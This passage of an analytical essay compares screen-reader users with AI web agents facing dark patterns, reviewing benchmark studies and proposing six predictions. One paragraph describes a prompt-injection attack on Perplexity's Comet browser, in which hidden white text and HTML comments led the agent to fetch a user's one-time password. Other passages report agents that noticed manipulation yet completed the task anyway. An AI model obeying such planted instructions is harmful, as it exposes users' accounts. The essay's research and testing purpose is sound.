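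The second premise fits a narrower group of cases: pre-ticked boxes without labels, advertisements marked only by a picture, buttons with the wrong name, and notices that the code places far from what they describe. The flaws that make such cases possible are common. In WebAIM's scan of a million home pages in February 2026, as Search Engine Journal reports it, 51% had form fields without labels, 46.3% had empty links and 30.6% had empty buttons. But the accessibility tree lacks information much more often than the gap costs anyone money, since a flaw such as an unlabelled search box is a nuisance but rarely leads anyone to buy anything.

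The accessibility tree can also contain false information. Search Engine Journal argues that a wrong ARIA attribute is worse for an agent than a missing one, because the agent can't tell that the attribute is wrong. This is sensible, and it applies to screen-reader users too. The statistic offered in support, that pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 detectable errors and pages without it averaged 42, is less convincing. Complicated pages need more ARIA and also have more places for errors, so ARIA may not be the cause of the difference.

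The same article wrongly says that because the browser builds the tree from the page that people see, the tree leaves a site "nothing to cloak". The dishonest shop's insurance button has the `aria-label` "Continue", so tree-reading visitors get a different page from the one sighted customers see.

### Whether agents respond as screen-reader users do

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer, such as putting a 10-inch frying pan in a Walmart basket, then gave the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. With a mouse and keyboard, the agent completed 78% of the tasks, compared with about 85% for the blind and low-vision participants and 99% for the sighted ones. It completed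 42% with only a keyboard, which is how most blind people work.

For this argument, how the agent failed matters more than how often. The blind and low-vision participants looked for confirmation such as "Saved" or "Added to cart" before considering a task finished, but the agent often completed every intermediate step and stopped without pressing the last button. When something went wrong, people usually selected the right item or repeated the latest step, while the keyboard-only agent often replayed a long sequence or started again. People also checked which window was active, whereas the agent often kept sending commands to the wrong application after a dialog opened.

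Checking of this kind could protect a customer from a dark pattern. Someone who waits to hear what is in the basket may hear about the insurance, which an agent that doesn't check would miss. On this evidence, agents and screen-reader users differ in a habit they must share for the third premise to hold.

The study does not test the premise, though. None of its tasks involved deception, and the keyboard-only agent shared a blind user's controls but worked from screenshots of the whole desktop. NVDA ran in the background, but the agent received neither its speech nor the accessibility tree. The agent with a mouse also skipped final confirmations, so the keyboard restriction can't be the whole cause, and newer models may be more careful. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recommend giving an agent the screen reader's output and the tree, which would make a much better comparison with screen-reader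 users.

They also ran the agent with a magnified display and report that it completed 28% of the tasks. Elsewhere they say it completed only one browsing task and one workflow task, which would be 3%. Neither figure can support a conclusion about people who use magnifiers.

An agent can take in a whole tree at once, which undermines several of the parallels with screen-reader users. Listeners can miss Gmail's question mark, a late cookie notice or the insurance box because they skip past it or stop before they reach it. A full snapshot would include all three. An agent may still give them too little weight, but that is a different mistake from never hearing them.

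Agents don't get tired, either, whereas one SocialGram user blamed tiredness for near-mistakes during the long deletion process. Long tasks could still lead an agent to similar mistakes, because its record of earlier pages and actions keeps growing. Vardanyan says failures become more likely when the model loses track of relevant elements in a long history. Developers can compress the history, but a careless summary might drop the $40 price that the agent should compare with the final total.

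Long-time screen-reader users have learned when to be suspicious. In *Revealed or Reinforced*, one woman said an iPhone course had really helped her, and the researchers suggest that people who know how accessible apps normally behave are better at noticing when an app behaves differently. A language model has presumably been trained on many descriptions of dark patterns, and Guo and colleagues think a capable agent might avoid them better than its user would. But experience teaches people to check for pre-ticked boxes each time, which is different from knowing that shops use them. An agent may also start each purchase with no memory of last month's unexpected bill, unless its developers have given it a way to keep one.

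Agents can be made to follow instructions hidden in a web page, a weakness that blind people don't share. Vardanyan describes an attack that the Brave browser's security team demonstrated on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The team hid instructions in white text on a white background or in HTML comments, which are notes in the code that browsers don't display. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it followed the instructions and took actions such as fetching a one-time password from the user's email. A screen reader would normally read the white text aloud too, because text stays in the accessibility tree whatever its colour, but a blind visitor would hear a strange sentence about passwords and ignore it. Because people hardly ever obey a web page in this way, studies of people can't show how often agents will.

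Blind people also differ in how they use screen readers. For a task on Target's website, one participant in the A11y-CUA study used 479 actions, mostly stepping from item to item, while another used more shortcuts and needed 298. Only some of these people will miss a badly placed disclosure. Copies of one agent are likely to be more alike, and Kumar points out that an agent can repeat the same mistake across many transactions in the time a person needs for one.

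Similar behaviour in agents and screen-reader users would not be enough to establish the third premise. Guo and colleagues found that their agents avoided preselected options less than half the time, but so did 29 people shopping on an ordinary laptop. An agent that leaves preselected insurance ticked may be behaving like people in general. Evidence for the third premise has to show agents making the mistakes that distinguish screen-reader users from sighted users, but most studies of screen-reader users have no sighted comparison group.

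### Whether builders treat both readers alike

The dentist whose cancel button was labeled "submit" probably never thought about blind patients. An agent that reads the accessibility tree would get the same wrong label for the same reason. Most deception of blind people seems to be accidental in this way, and the fourth premise holds for old, uncorrected mistakes.

It is less secure for new pages, because businesses want agents to visit. Kumar writes that AI agents now make more web requests than people do. Search Engine Journal gives a more modest figure from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. In the week to 5 June 2026, bots of all kinds, including scrapers, made 57.2% of requests for web pages. Even that figure would give a shop reason to start caring what machines read on its pages.

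OpenAI has told website owners to add descriptive roles, labels and states for AI agents. In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* (2025), the accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli predicts that search marketers will stuff these attributes with keywords, as they have done for decades with alt text. He plainly dislikes OpenAI, but he says he has already seen the practice in `aria-label`. Blind visitors would then have to listen to sales copy written for machines. Marketers would cause this new problem by accident while deliberately targeting agents.

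Work done for agents could also help blind people, since screen readers can use the same button names. Zong and Elavsky (2026), in *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People*, think the overlap is "narrower than it appears". One example is llms.txt, a convention for offering a site's contents to language models as plain text. A model can take in the whole file at once, but a screen-reader user needs headings, landmarks and descriptive links to navigate it. They also expect site owners to have less reason to write alt text as models get better at reading pictures. If they are right, agents and blind people will use increasingly different pages, and findings about blind people will become a poorer guide to agents.

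### Disabled people as stand-ins for machines

Zong and Elavsky also object on moral grounds to the premise that disabled people's needs "require a commercial co-signer before they merit action". Blind people, they say, spent decades asking for concise, structured text, largely in vain, and developers now willingly supply something like it because AI systems can use it. Zong and Elavsky compare this with kerb ramps, which disabled activists in Berkeley poured themselves in the early 1970s and which delivery robots now use. In 2019 a delivery robot reportedly blocked a wheelchair user from reaching a ramp in Pittsburgh.

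Their complaint is about how companies justify accessibility, and they don't discuss using studies of blind people to predict what machines will do. It still partly applies here. It would be wrong to care about a blind customer's unwanted insurance only because an agent might buy it too. She has lost $6.99 whether or not the comparison with agents holds, and her loss is at least as good a reason to fix the page as any prediction about agents.

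A related objection, from critics cited by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, is that simulating disability reinforces stereotypes, misrepresents disabled people's lives and excludes them from design. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues accept these criticisms but think agents that imitate blind users might help in early testing, when designers can't involve people directly. Their results give a practical reason for caution, because the keyboard-only agent failed more than half of the tasks and skipped checks that real users made.

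Reasoning from blind people to agents also misrepresents people whenever it treats a screen-reader user as a passive receiver of the accessibility tree. The people in these studies cross-check labels, remember which companies have tricked them and abandon shops that annoy them. Ignoring this would be disrespectful, and it would also be poor science because it would overestimate how similar screen-reader users and agents are.

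### Six predictions

For some agents and some kinds of deception, the premises hold well enough to be worth testing. The first four predictions below depend on what the tree contains. To test them, a researcher should run the same model twice, once with the tree and once with a screenshot. If the model behaves the same both times, the representation doesn't matter. The last two predictions would probably hold for sighted people too, so confirming them would add little support for the comparison with screen-reader users.

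1. Agents will guess at unlabelled controls, as people did in the interviews by Lewis and colleagues. An agent that expects a "Continue" button should press a nameless one in the right place. The prediction fails if agents that read the tree usually stop, ask the user or request another view of the page. The researcher has to record what the button actually did, because a wrong guess can end in an order that looks perfectly normal.

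2. Agents will accept items whose disclosure lies outside the accessible name. The human evidence is the blended advertisements that deceived many of the people whom Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed. The lamp shop could test this with three versions of the bulbs: "Ad" inside the link's name, "Ad" as a separate piece of text beside the link, and "Ad" only as a background image. The third version is too easy to predict, since an agent that never receives the word can only infer it from the context. The second is more informative. A listener who jumps between links skips the separate text, but an agent has it in the snapshot. If agents avoid the advertisement as often in the second version as in the first, the prediction fails where it matters most, and taking in the whole page protects them from a mistake that catches listeners.

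3. Agents will be steered less by colour and size when they read the tree. This rests on the finding that speech removes visual emphasis, though nobody has measured whether that changes what listeners choose. For an agent that receives only the tree, the prediction is true almost by definition, since the colours never arrive. The useful test involves agents that receive both the tree and a screenshot. The researcher should change the colours and sizes but keep the order of the buttons, because order can steer a reader too. If these agents change their choices as much as agents that see only screenshots, adding the tree has given them no protection.

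4. Agents that read the tree will notice preselected states more often than agents that see only screenshots, but not reliably. TalkBack could reveal SocialGram's preselected plan, but most of the screen-reader users did not report noticing it. Two results would count against the prediction. Agents might catch no more ticks with the tree than with a screenshot, or they might catch nearly all of them. The instructions should say to buy the lamp and nothing else, so that leaving the insurance in is clearly a mistake. Researchers should also count noticing and buying separately. An agent could mention the word "checked" in its reasoning and pay for the insurance anyway, which would raise its susceptibility rate even though it had noticed.

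5. Agents will do worse as steps and patterns accumulate. In SocialGram, screen-reader users fell further behind magnifier users during the long deletion process than during sign-up. Some decline is simple arithmetic. An agent with a 2% chance of a wrong press on each screen has about an 8% chance of at least one over four screens, and about 21% over twelve, even if it is no worse on the last screen than on the first. The prediction is that the chance per screen rises as well. It fails if that chance stays flat when a researcher adds screens to an otherwise identical cancellation. For several patterns on one page, the comparison is with what each pattern does alone. If an agent avoids one pattern 80% of the time and another 70%, it should avoid both 56% of the time if they don't affect each other, and the prediction requires a lower figure.

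6. Textual persuasion will move agents whatever their input. The people whom Lewis and colleagues interviewed reported no accessibility-related trouble with scarcity or social proof, which suggests that such messages survive being read aloud. Evidence from silence makes this the weakest of the six human foundations. Screen-reader users can also skip persuasive text, whereas an agent that receives the full page has the text in front of it. A fair test would add "Only 3 left in stock" to one version of the page and a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "Ships in a cardboard box", to another. The prediction fails if the two versions produce the same choices, or if the stock message changes what agents buy when they read the tree but not when they see a screenshot.

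## What experiments on web agents show

The experiments that tested web agents against dark patterns are relevant to the six predictions because some of the agents received page elements as text while others received only screenshots. The experiments were not designed to compare agents with screen-reader users.

### The main experiments

For SusBench, Guo and colleagues wrote a browser extension that adds dark patterns to live websites as the pages load. They gave five agents 313 tasks on 55 sites that sell things such as clothes, pizza and bus tickets. Twenty-nine people with a median age of 25 each did 10 to 20 of the tasks. All but four believed the dark patterns came from the websites themselves.

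Ersoy and colleagues built four websites: a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site. They could switch 14 dark patterns on or off, including one that adds a warranty to the basket without notice. They tested six agents, all using GPT-4o, and no people. The agents ran 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) tested agents on 700 tasks, 600 on pages generated by a language model and 100 on archived copies of real websites. The researchers also made a version of each generated page without its dark pattern. On these clean pages, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and never did what the dark pattern was meant to make them do, so the dark patterns clearly caused the agents' problems on the original pages. They compared the agents with 200 people, although their ethics statement says that no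 human subjects were involved.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Agents' susceptibility rate | People's susceptibility rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 313 on live websites | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 32–38% | 32.5% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | 88 combinations on purpose-built websites | GPT-4o | 12–72%, average 41% | Not measured |
| Cuvin and colleagues | 600 on generated pages | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 | 60–79% | 31% |
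| Cuvin and colleagues | 100 on archived pages | The same | 55–71% | 33% |

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Notre Dame, Northeastern and other universities, looks more closely at why agents fail. The researchers tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern, recording separately whether an agent's written reasoning mentioned the manipulation and whether the agent avoided it. They then compared the best agent with people working alone and with people supervising it. Supervision improved avoidance, but it also narrowed people's attention and gave them more to keep in mind. Tran's *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, an undated article from Northeastern, reports that people supervising an agent fell for dark patterns more often, which conflicts with the paper's abstract.

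All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates in the table may be too high or too low for current agents. Newer tests exist, such as *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), which uses simulated websites.

### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5 fell for 32% of the dark patterns in SusBench and 71% of those on the generated pages in DECEPTICON. Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 34% or 38% in SusBench, depending on its software, and 68% in DECEPTICON. People fell for about a third in both. Agents therefore look about as easy to deceive as people in SusBench and about twice as easy in DECEPTICON.

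Part of the difference may come from how Cuvin and colleagues made their pages. They had an agent try each generated page, then used the result to revise the page once and make the dark pattern harder. No person tried the pages at this step, so the procedure may have produced pages that are especially hard for agents. It can't be the whole explanation, because agents also did much worse than people on the archived pages, which did not go through this procedure.

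The instructions also differed. Guo and colleagues gave specific ones, such as to add a particular jacket in a particular colour and size to the basket. One DECEPTICON task was to buy "the best Air Fryer". If a customer asks for the best air fryer, a false claim that one is popular or nearly sold out can look like a reason to choose it.

The results also depend on how a study defines deception. SusBench counted a person or agent as deceived by hidden information if they never clicked the line "See extra fee of the product". About 90% of agents' runs and 82% of people's failed this test. But someone who doesn't look up a fee may still have bought the right product at a price they would have accepted.

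### Agents that fail and look resistant

Ersoy and colleagues recorded both whether the agent completed its task and whether it fell for the dark pattern. An agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy an unwanted warranty, so the last column below, calculated from their percentages, leaves out the runs in which the agent failed the task.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Susceptibility rate, all runs | Susceptibility rate, completed runs |
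|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| Skyvern | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 46% | 64% |
| Agent-E | 30% | 12% | 28% |
| WebArena | 23% | 15% | 22% |
| VisualWebArena | 19% | 31% | 31% |

Agent-E's rate of falling for dark patterns more than doubles when only completed runs count. The researchers also watched recordings of 50 runs in which an agent had neither completed the task nor fallen for the dark pattern. In most, the agent had got stuck or failed before the dark pattern could take effect, and deliberate avoidance was less common.

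Failure to complete tasks doesn't fully explain the difference between agents. Among completed runs, BrowserUse still fell for dark patterns more than three times as often as WebArena. The weaker agents may have completed mainly the tasks whose dark patterns were easy to get past, but we can't tell from the percentages.

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, saw the same problem while developing a model that checks an agent's clicks. Without the check, an agent using Qwen3-VL-4B completed 6.5% of 200 tasks and was deceived in 2%, while an agent using UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 43.5% and was deceived in 23.5%. The Qwen agent's lower deception rate would be of little benefit to a customer, because it would also fail to make most of the purchases she asked for.

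This makes it harder to judge the claim by Cuvin and colleagues that more capable models are easier to deceive. They tested four sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL, and its susceptibility rate rose from about 40% for the smallest (their text and chart give different values) to 74% for the largest. But the share of tasks completed also rose, from 12% to 39%, so some of the smallest model's resistance may have been incompetence. That explanation is less convincing for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers let it reason for longer, its susceptibility rate rose from about 38% to 71%, while its completion rate rose only from 16% to 27%. But GPT-5, the newest of the four models that ran in the same software, had the lowest susceptibility rate. We can't tell from these results whether newer models will be easier or harder to deceive.

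Experiments that imitate assistive technology face the same difficulty. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested Claude and Qwen3-VL-32B. Qwen completed 20% of their tasks under normal conditions, but none with only a keyboard or with a magnified display. If the tasks had contained dark patterns, Qwen would have appeared fully resistant to them in those two conditions because it failed every task. More recently, *Are We There Yet?* (2026) assessed computer-use agents for blind people on desktop applications.

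### Separating the input from the software

One comparison in SusBench nearly isolates the effect of an agent's input. SusBench tested Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use, which supplies page elements with screenshots, and in Anthropic's Computer Use, which supplies only screenshots. The table gives susceptibility rates.

| Dark pattern | People | Claude, elements and screenshots | Claude, screenshots only |
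|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Preselected option | 56% | 67% | 81% |
| Trick wording | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Disguised advertisement | 40% | 53% | 16% |
| Confirmshaming | 15% | 13% | 3% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 14% | 7% | 34% |
| False social proof | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Forced action | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| False hierarchy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two versions of Claude still differ in more than their input, because Browser Use gives the model its own instructions and draws boxes around clickable elements. Each percentage is also based on only about 30 tasks. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between people and agents overall. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they also found no significant difference on any single dark pattern, either between two agents or between an agent and people. The two versions of Claude differ most on disguised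 advertisements and pop-ups. In both cases the researchers found a plausible cause in the recordings, which is better evidence than the percentages alone.

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that susceptibility depends mainly on the model rather than the software around it, called the harness, but their figures only weakly support this. Four models in the same harness had rates within eight percentage points of each other. The two agents with other harnesses had lower rates, but they also used other models. Ersoy and colleagues ran GPT-4o in all six of their agents and got rates from 12% to 72%. Some of that range reflects failed tasks, but the choice of model can't explain any of it. *Harness Matters* (2026) examines how the harness affects web agents' security.

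The way an experimenter answers an agent's questions can also change the result. OpenAI's agent in SusBench often stopped to ask for confirmation. Guo and colleagues had another model reply, and it said "yes" to every request for permission. A customer who was asked about the lamp insurance might have said no, so the agent's rate of 36% may be higher than it would be with its user present.

*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses a cleaner experimental design, though it tests misleading charts. It pairs each honest page with a misleading one that has the same workflow, available actions and scoring, so only the chart evidence differs.

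### Prediction 1, guessing at unlabelled controls: untested

Ersoy and colleagues came closest to testing this by altering a pop-up in their shop. Its "continue" button starts a free trial that later charges the customer's card, and the option to refuse is behind "more options". In some versions they replaced the text with images of text, removed the ARIA attributes, or did both. In another they used a different library of interface components.

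With these changes to the code, BrowserUse completed 83% fewer tasks than with the original pop-up and fell for the pop-up 42% less often. Skyvern completed 58% fewer tasks but fell for the pop-up only 8% less often. The researchers suspect that the agents stalled because they couldn't tell what the buttons did. Stalling would count against the prediction, but Skyvern evidently still accepted the trial in most of the runs where it would have before.

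The experiment can't settle the matter, because the researchers give one combined result for all four code changes. Removing a button's ARIA attributes also doesn't necessarily leave it without a name, since the browser can use the text inside it. The researchers tested only one pop-up and ran each version only three times per agent. Three of the six agents had always failed the task with the original pop-up and never fallen for it, so neither their success rate nor their deception rate could fall.

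### Prediction 2, disclosures outside the accessible name: supported, on limited evidence

On the Starbucks website, Guo and colleagues added a false button near the real checkout button, with the word "Advertisement" in small text above it. Browser Use drew a box around the button but left out the label. The researchers think this may have led the model to mistake the advertisement for the real checkout. Agents that worked only from screenshots received the button and the label in the same image. Claude fell for 53% of the disguised advertisements in Browser Use and 16% from screenshots alone.

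A screen-reader user can miss a separate label by jumping between links, but here the agent's software had separated the label from the button. Browser Use also sends the model a screenshot, so the word "Advertisement" was still available to it, but having both inputs did not reliably protect it.

There are reasons for caution. The researchers explained only some of the cases this way. Browser Use reads parsed HTML rather than the accessibility tree, and another tool might keep the label next to its button. When GPT-5 ran in Browser Use, it fell for 31% of the disguised advertisements, so some models may make better use of the screenshot. People fell for 40% of these advertisements even with the label in view, so missing a small label is not unique to screen-reader users.

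### Prediction 3, less steering by colour and size: weakly supported

Structured input helped agents dismiss pop-up advertisements. Guo and colleagues added a pop-up with a hard-to-see close button to the UPS website, and Browser Use detected the button and drew a box around it. Across all the pop-ups, agents in Browser Use fell for between 0% and 7%, people for 14%, and each screenshot-only agent for 34%. At least one agent or person fell for the pop-up in 19 tasks, and in 16 of those only people or screenshot-only agents did.

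TalkBack revealed SocialGram's preselected plan in a similar way. But we don't know whether the list of page elements or the box on the screenshot helped, and the researchers didn't test the same pop-ups with a clearly visible close button.

SusBench also includes false hierarchy, which should be the most direct test. But people and four of the agents always avoided the trick by choosing the less prominent option, and OpenAI's agent did so 95% of the time, so structured input could hardly have improved the results. Guo and colleagues suggest that people have learned to resist false hierarchy because it is so common.

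Ersoy and colleagues compared three agents with and without vision. With vision, BrowserUse and WebArena became more susceptible to dark patterns and DoBrowser became less susceptible, while all three completed fewer tasks. In the main experiment, WebArena, which reads only text, fell for 15% of the dark patterns, compared with 31% for VisualWebArena, which adds images to the same design.

This is only weak support for the prediction, even though the agent that couldn't see colours was deceived less often. Nearly all of the increase in deception with images came from runs in which the agent also failed its task, which rose from 10% to 26% of all runs. Runs in which it was deceived and still completed the task rose only from 5% to 6%. Images may simply have helped the agent to press a button in a pop-up where it would otherwise have got stuck. The comparison also covers every kind of dark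 pattern, not only those that depend on appearance.

In another test, the researchers changed how the subscription pop-up looked, for example by making the accept button larger and moving it to the top. BrowserUse and Skyvern fell for it as often as before. DoBrowser stopped falling for it but also stopped completing the task. Because the researchers changed the button's size and position together, the test couldn't separate their effects.

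### Prediction 4, noticing preselected options: partly supported

The agents often left preselected options in place. The best of the five, GPT-5 in Browser Use, left 63% of them, compared with 56% for people.

It is less clear whether structured input helps. Claude left 67% in place with page elements and 81% without them, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro also received page elements and left 87% in place, which is worse than either screenshot-only agent.

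Guo and colleagues did not report separately whether the agents noticed the option. Tang and colleagues did measure noticing, and their agents often failed to recognise dark patterns. While subscribing to a content creator, one agent using GPT-4o misread a confusing question about personalised advertising and agreed to the advertising because it believed the subscription required this. Even when agents recognised a dark pattern, they tended to put completing the task first.

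Sighted people are also bad at catching unrequested extras. In DECEPTICON, people fell for 54.5% of the sneaking patterns, which include pre-selected add-ons and items the shop adds to the cart. The agents' rates ranged from 50% to 86%. Sneaking was the only category in which any agent did better than people. The experiment gives no reason to think that screen-reader users' experience predicts this mistake in agents better than sighted people's does.

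### Prediction 5, more patterns and more steps: patterns weakly supported, steps untested

Ersoy and colleagues also put several dark patterns on the same website. They tested 57 combinations with two patterns, 18 with three and 4 with four. As the number of patterns grew, agents completed fewer tasks. They were also more likely to fall for at least one pattern, partly because each added pattern gave them another chance to do so.

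The researchers also compared how often agents fell for the same pattern alone and alongside others, which is closer to the test the prediction requires. Some patterns that had never worked alone worked in combination. For example, Skyvern dismissed a confirmshaming pop-up on the health website when it was the only dark pattern, but when two others were present, it fell for all three.

BrowserUse ignored a request for a political donation when that was the only dark pattern on the news site. With three others present, it opened several dialogs and then pressed "donate now" on the page behind them. It was working from HTML and the accessibility tree, without vision. The researchers suggest that either the agent's software discarded the information that a dialog was open or the extra code confused the model. Vardanyan had warned of a similar weakness in accessibility-tree snapshots that don't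 show which layer is in front.

This evidence is limited because each combination ran only three times per agent. If an agent falls for a pattern 15% of the time, it has about a 61% chance of avoiding it in all three runs, which would make the pattern seem harmless. If the pattern then worked once in a later test, that would look like a new effect.

The part of the prediction about steps remains open. Cuvin and colleagues found that obstruction worked on agents 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 44% for people. That fits the idea that long processes are hard for agents, but the researchers did not compare short and long versions of the same process.

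### Prediction 6, persuasive text: conflicting evidence

In SusBench, false social proof worked on each of the five agents about 6% or 7% of the time, and on people 9% of the time. In DECEPTICON, social proof worked on agents between 60% and 94% of the time, and on people 18% of the time. Urgency worked on agents between 50% and 88% of the time, and on 23% of people.

A likely reason is that the agents had different tasks in the two experiments. SusBench showed a popularity claim above a button for a free trial, with "No, thanks" as the alternative. The agent had a specific purchase to make and no reason to want the trial. A person who asks for the best air fryer leaves the choice to the agent, so claims about the products matter more. An agent told to find a good lamp might choose one because "35 people added this item to cart", while an agent told to buy the $40 lamp and nothing else should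 be able to ignore that claim.

One example with Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how such a claim can influence a later choice. The agent saw a pop-up message to buy Air Fryer B before it was "Gone Forever". When allowed little reasoning, it called this "classic marketing", closed the pop-up and chose a different air fryer. When allowed much more, it also closed the pop-up, but the message stayed in its record. The agent later cited the message as a possible sign that Air Fryer B was worthwhile, and bought it.

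Neither experiment included a text-only agent, so neither shows whether persuasion works equally well through text and screenshots. Ersoy and colleagues did test text-only agents. WebArena fell for 25% of the patterns they classed as social engineering, and Agent-E, which condenses a page's HTML before sending it to the model, fell for 22%. This was the highest rate of any category for both agents. It suggests persuasion can influence a model without visual cues, but every one of these patterns also counted as interface interference, so wording may not have been the cause.

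The clean pages in DECEPTICON don't isolate the effect of the wording either, because Cuvin and colleagues removed the entire dark pattern from them, including any pop-up or button that carried the message.

### What these results can say about scam pages

Cuvin and colleagues excluded phishing because they define a dark pattern as part of a site's own design. In their tests, the agent could always avoid the trick and still complete the task. On a phishing page that imitates a bank, the agent should stop. Tang and colleagues observed agents that put completing the task first. Such agents might do badly on a phishing page, but we can't estimate how badly from a susceptibility rate measured on a genuine shop.

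Zhang and colleagues used pages that are somewhat closer to scams. They include overlays that imitate the next step of a task, and some tasks involve sites that distribute software. Without protection, the agent using UI-TARS was deceived in 22% of the software tasks and 32% of the booking tasks. These figures combine overlays with other kinds of deception, such as false urgency, so they don't give a rate for imitation alone.

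Some of the mistakes agents made in DECEPTICON could also matter on scam pages. In one task, two air fryers cost $882.90 each, but the page claimed that one had been reduced from $1,669.99. The agent believed the claim and chose that one. An agent that accepts a shop's claims about its prices may also accept a fake bank site's claim to be the bank. A researcher could test this with a copy of a bank's login page that differs from the original only in its address.

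## Site owners who write for the accessibility tree

The dark patterns in these experiments mostly imitated tricks that websites already use on people. A shop that wants agents' money could instead change only what agents read, which would be targeted deception. Deception is accidental when it misleads a reader the builder didn't have in mind, as the dental website's mislabelled cancel button apparently did. A pre-ticked box meant for hurried shoppers can also accidentally mislead an agent.

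### Why few sites targeted screen-reader users

Research on screen readers documents hardly any deception targeted at their users outside experiments. Researchers sent the phishing emails aimed at visually impaired people in Pakistan, and the dishonest shop with the false "Continue" label is hypothetical. Real cases may have gone unnoticed, but a simpler explanation is that targeting screen-reader users offered little profit.

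Suppose the lamp shop has 10,000 customers a month, 50 of whom use a screen reader. If 20 of them buy insurance because of the false label, the shop gains about $140 and risks a complaint. If agents place 2,000 of the other orders and are misled at the same rate, the shop gains about $5,600 more. These numbers are made up, and the share of web traffic that comes from bots doesn't measure how much agents buy. Still, a false label that wasn't worth the risk when it misled only blind customers could become worth it once agents read it too.

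Neglected pages are a limited precedent for pages written for agents, because their faults turn up in all sorts of places and many of them lose the shop sales. A seller who writes for agents can try ten versions of a label on an agent and keep the one that sells most. Doing that with blind customers would have been slow and expensive. Studies of screen-reader users therefore show where a page can mislead without any sign on the screen, but they probably underestimate how often a page tuned for agents would mislead them.

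### Advice from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI gave site owners a reason to write for agents when it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. It advised them to use ARIA in *Publishers and Developers*, a page of answers for website owners. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end Atlas on August 9, and it moved the browsing features into the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026). The help page that replaced the advice, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, doesn't mention ARIA.

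Marketers had already taken up the idea. The marketing agency Kick Point told its readers that Atlas's agents relied on ARIA instead of clicking through the visual interface, and that ARIA was "no longer just about compliance or serving users with disabilities". The claim about Atlas was probably too strong, since Atlas behaved in Vardanyan's test like an agent that reads screenshots. But a site owner who believed it would have started editing labels.

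Google has added an "agentic browsing" category to Lighthouse, its page auditor. According to Google's *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring*, the audit checks for controls without names, invalid roles, and working controls that are missing from the accessibility tree. It also checks for an llms.txt file and measures whether the layout shifts after loading, which can make an agent click the wrong thing. Classmethod examined the raw output and found six checks, of which only those for the accessibility tree and layout shift are given any weight. DebugBear describes the category as still under development and says a site can pass without any new AI features.

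Google's *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* says that "Accessibility is for humans first", and most of these checks would help a blind customer too. But an insurance button with the false `aria-label` "Continue" has a name, so by Google's description it should pass. HTTP Archive, which runs Lighthouse on millions of sites each month, warns that common automated tools detect less than half of accessibility errors, and that scores become unreliable once people aim for them.

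Google also encourages developers to adopt WebMCP, an interface through which a site describes its forms and functions directly to agents. A blind customer might notice a misleading `aria-label` and complain, but no customer, sighted or blind, would come across a false WebMCP description in ordinary use.

### WebAIM's 2026 survey of home pages

Web labels were already poor when advice about them appeared. WebAIM scans a million home pages every February. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from WebAIM's earlier report (WebAIM, 2025). For 2026, the number of errors comes from WebAIM, and the other figures come from *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026). The 2024 figure for ARIA is calculated from WebAIM's growth rate.

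| Average home page | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable accessibility errors | 56.8 | 51 | 56.1 |
| Page elements | 1,173 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| ARIA attributes | About 89 | 106 | Over 133 |
| Share of pages with a detectable WCAG failure | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |

WebAIM correctly concludes that the web is less accessible than it was a year ago. But the 2026 figures for errors and failures are close to those for 2024, so the web has lost one year's improvement rather than begun a long decline. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, thinks a statistician would probably treat the change in the share of failing pages as normal variation.

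The growth of ARIA is much clearer, but the advice about agents can't explain most of it. The number of ARIA labels and descriptions had already risen 28% in the year to February 2025, before Atlas existed. The 2026 scan took place only four months after OpenAI's advice. Also, WebAIM counts attributes without judging why somebody wrote them, so its figures can't show how many labels are for machines.

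ARIA is at most part of the reason for the extra errors, since errors increased more on pages without it. Between the 2025 and 2026 scans, the average rose by 15 errors on those pages and by about 2 on pages with ARIA. The two groups didn't contain the same pages each year, though, because some sites adopted ARIA between the scans.

Shopping sites had the most errors of any category in the 2025 report, averaging 71.2 per home page, 40% above the overall average. WebAIM also found that advertisements were among the strongest predictors of errors. Shopping agents will therefore encounter a lot of accidental deception, whether or not anyone targets them. These errors will also make deliberate deception harder to spot, because a false label looks less suspicious on a page with 70 other faults.

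### Hidden text that made agents click

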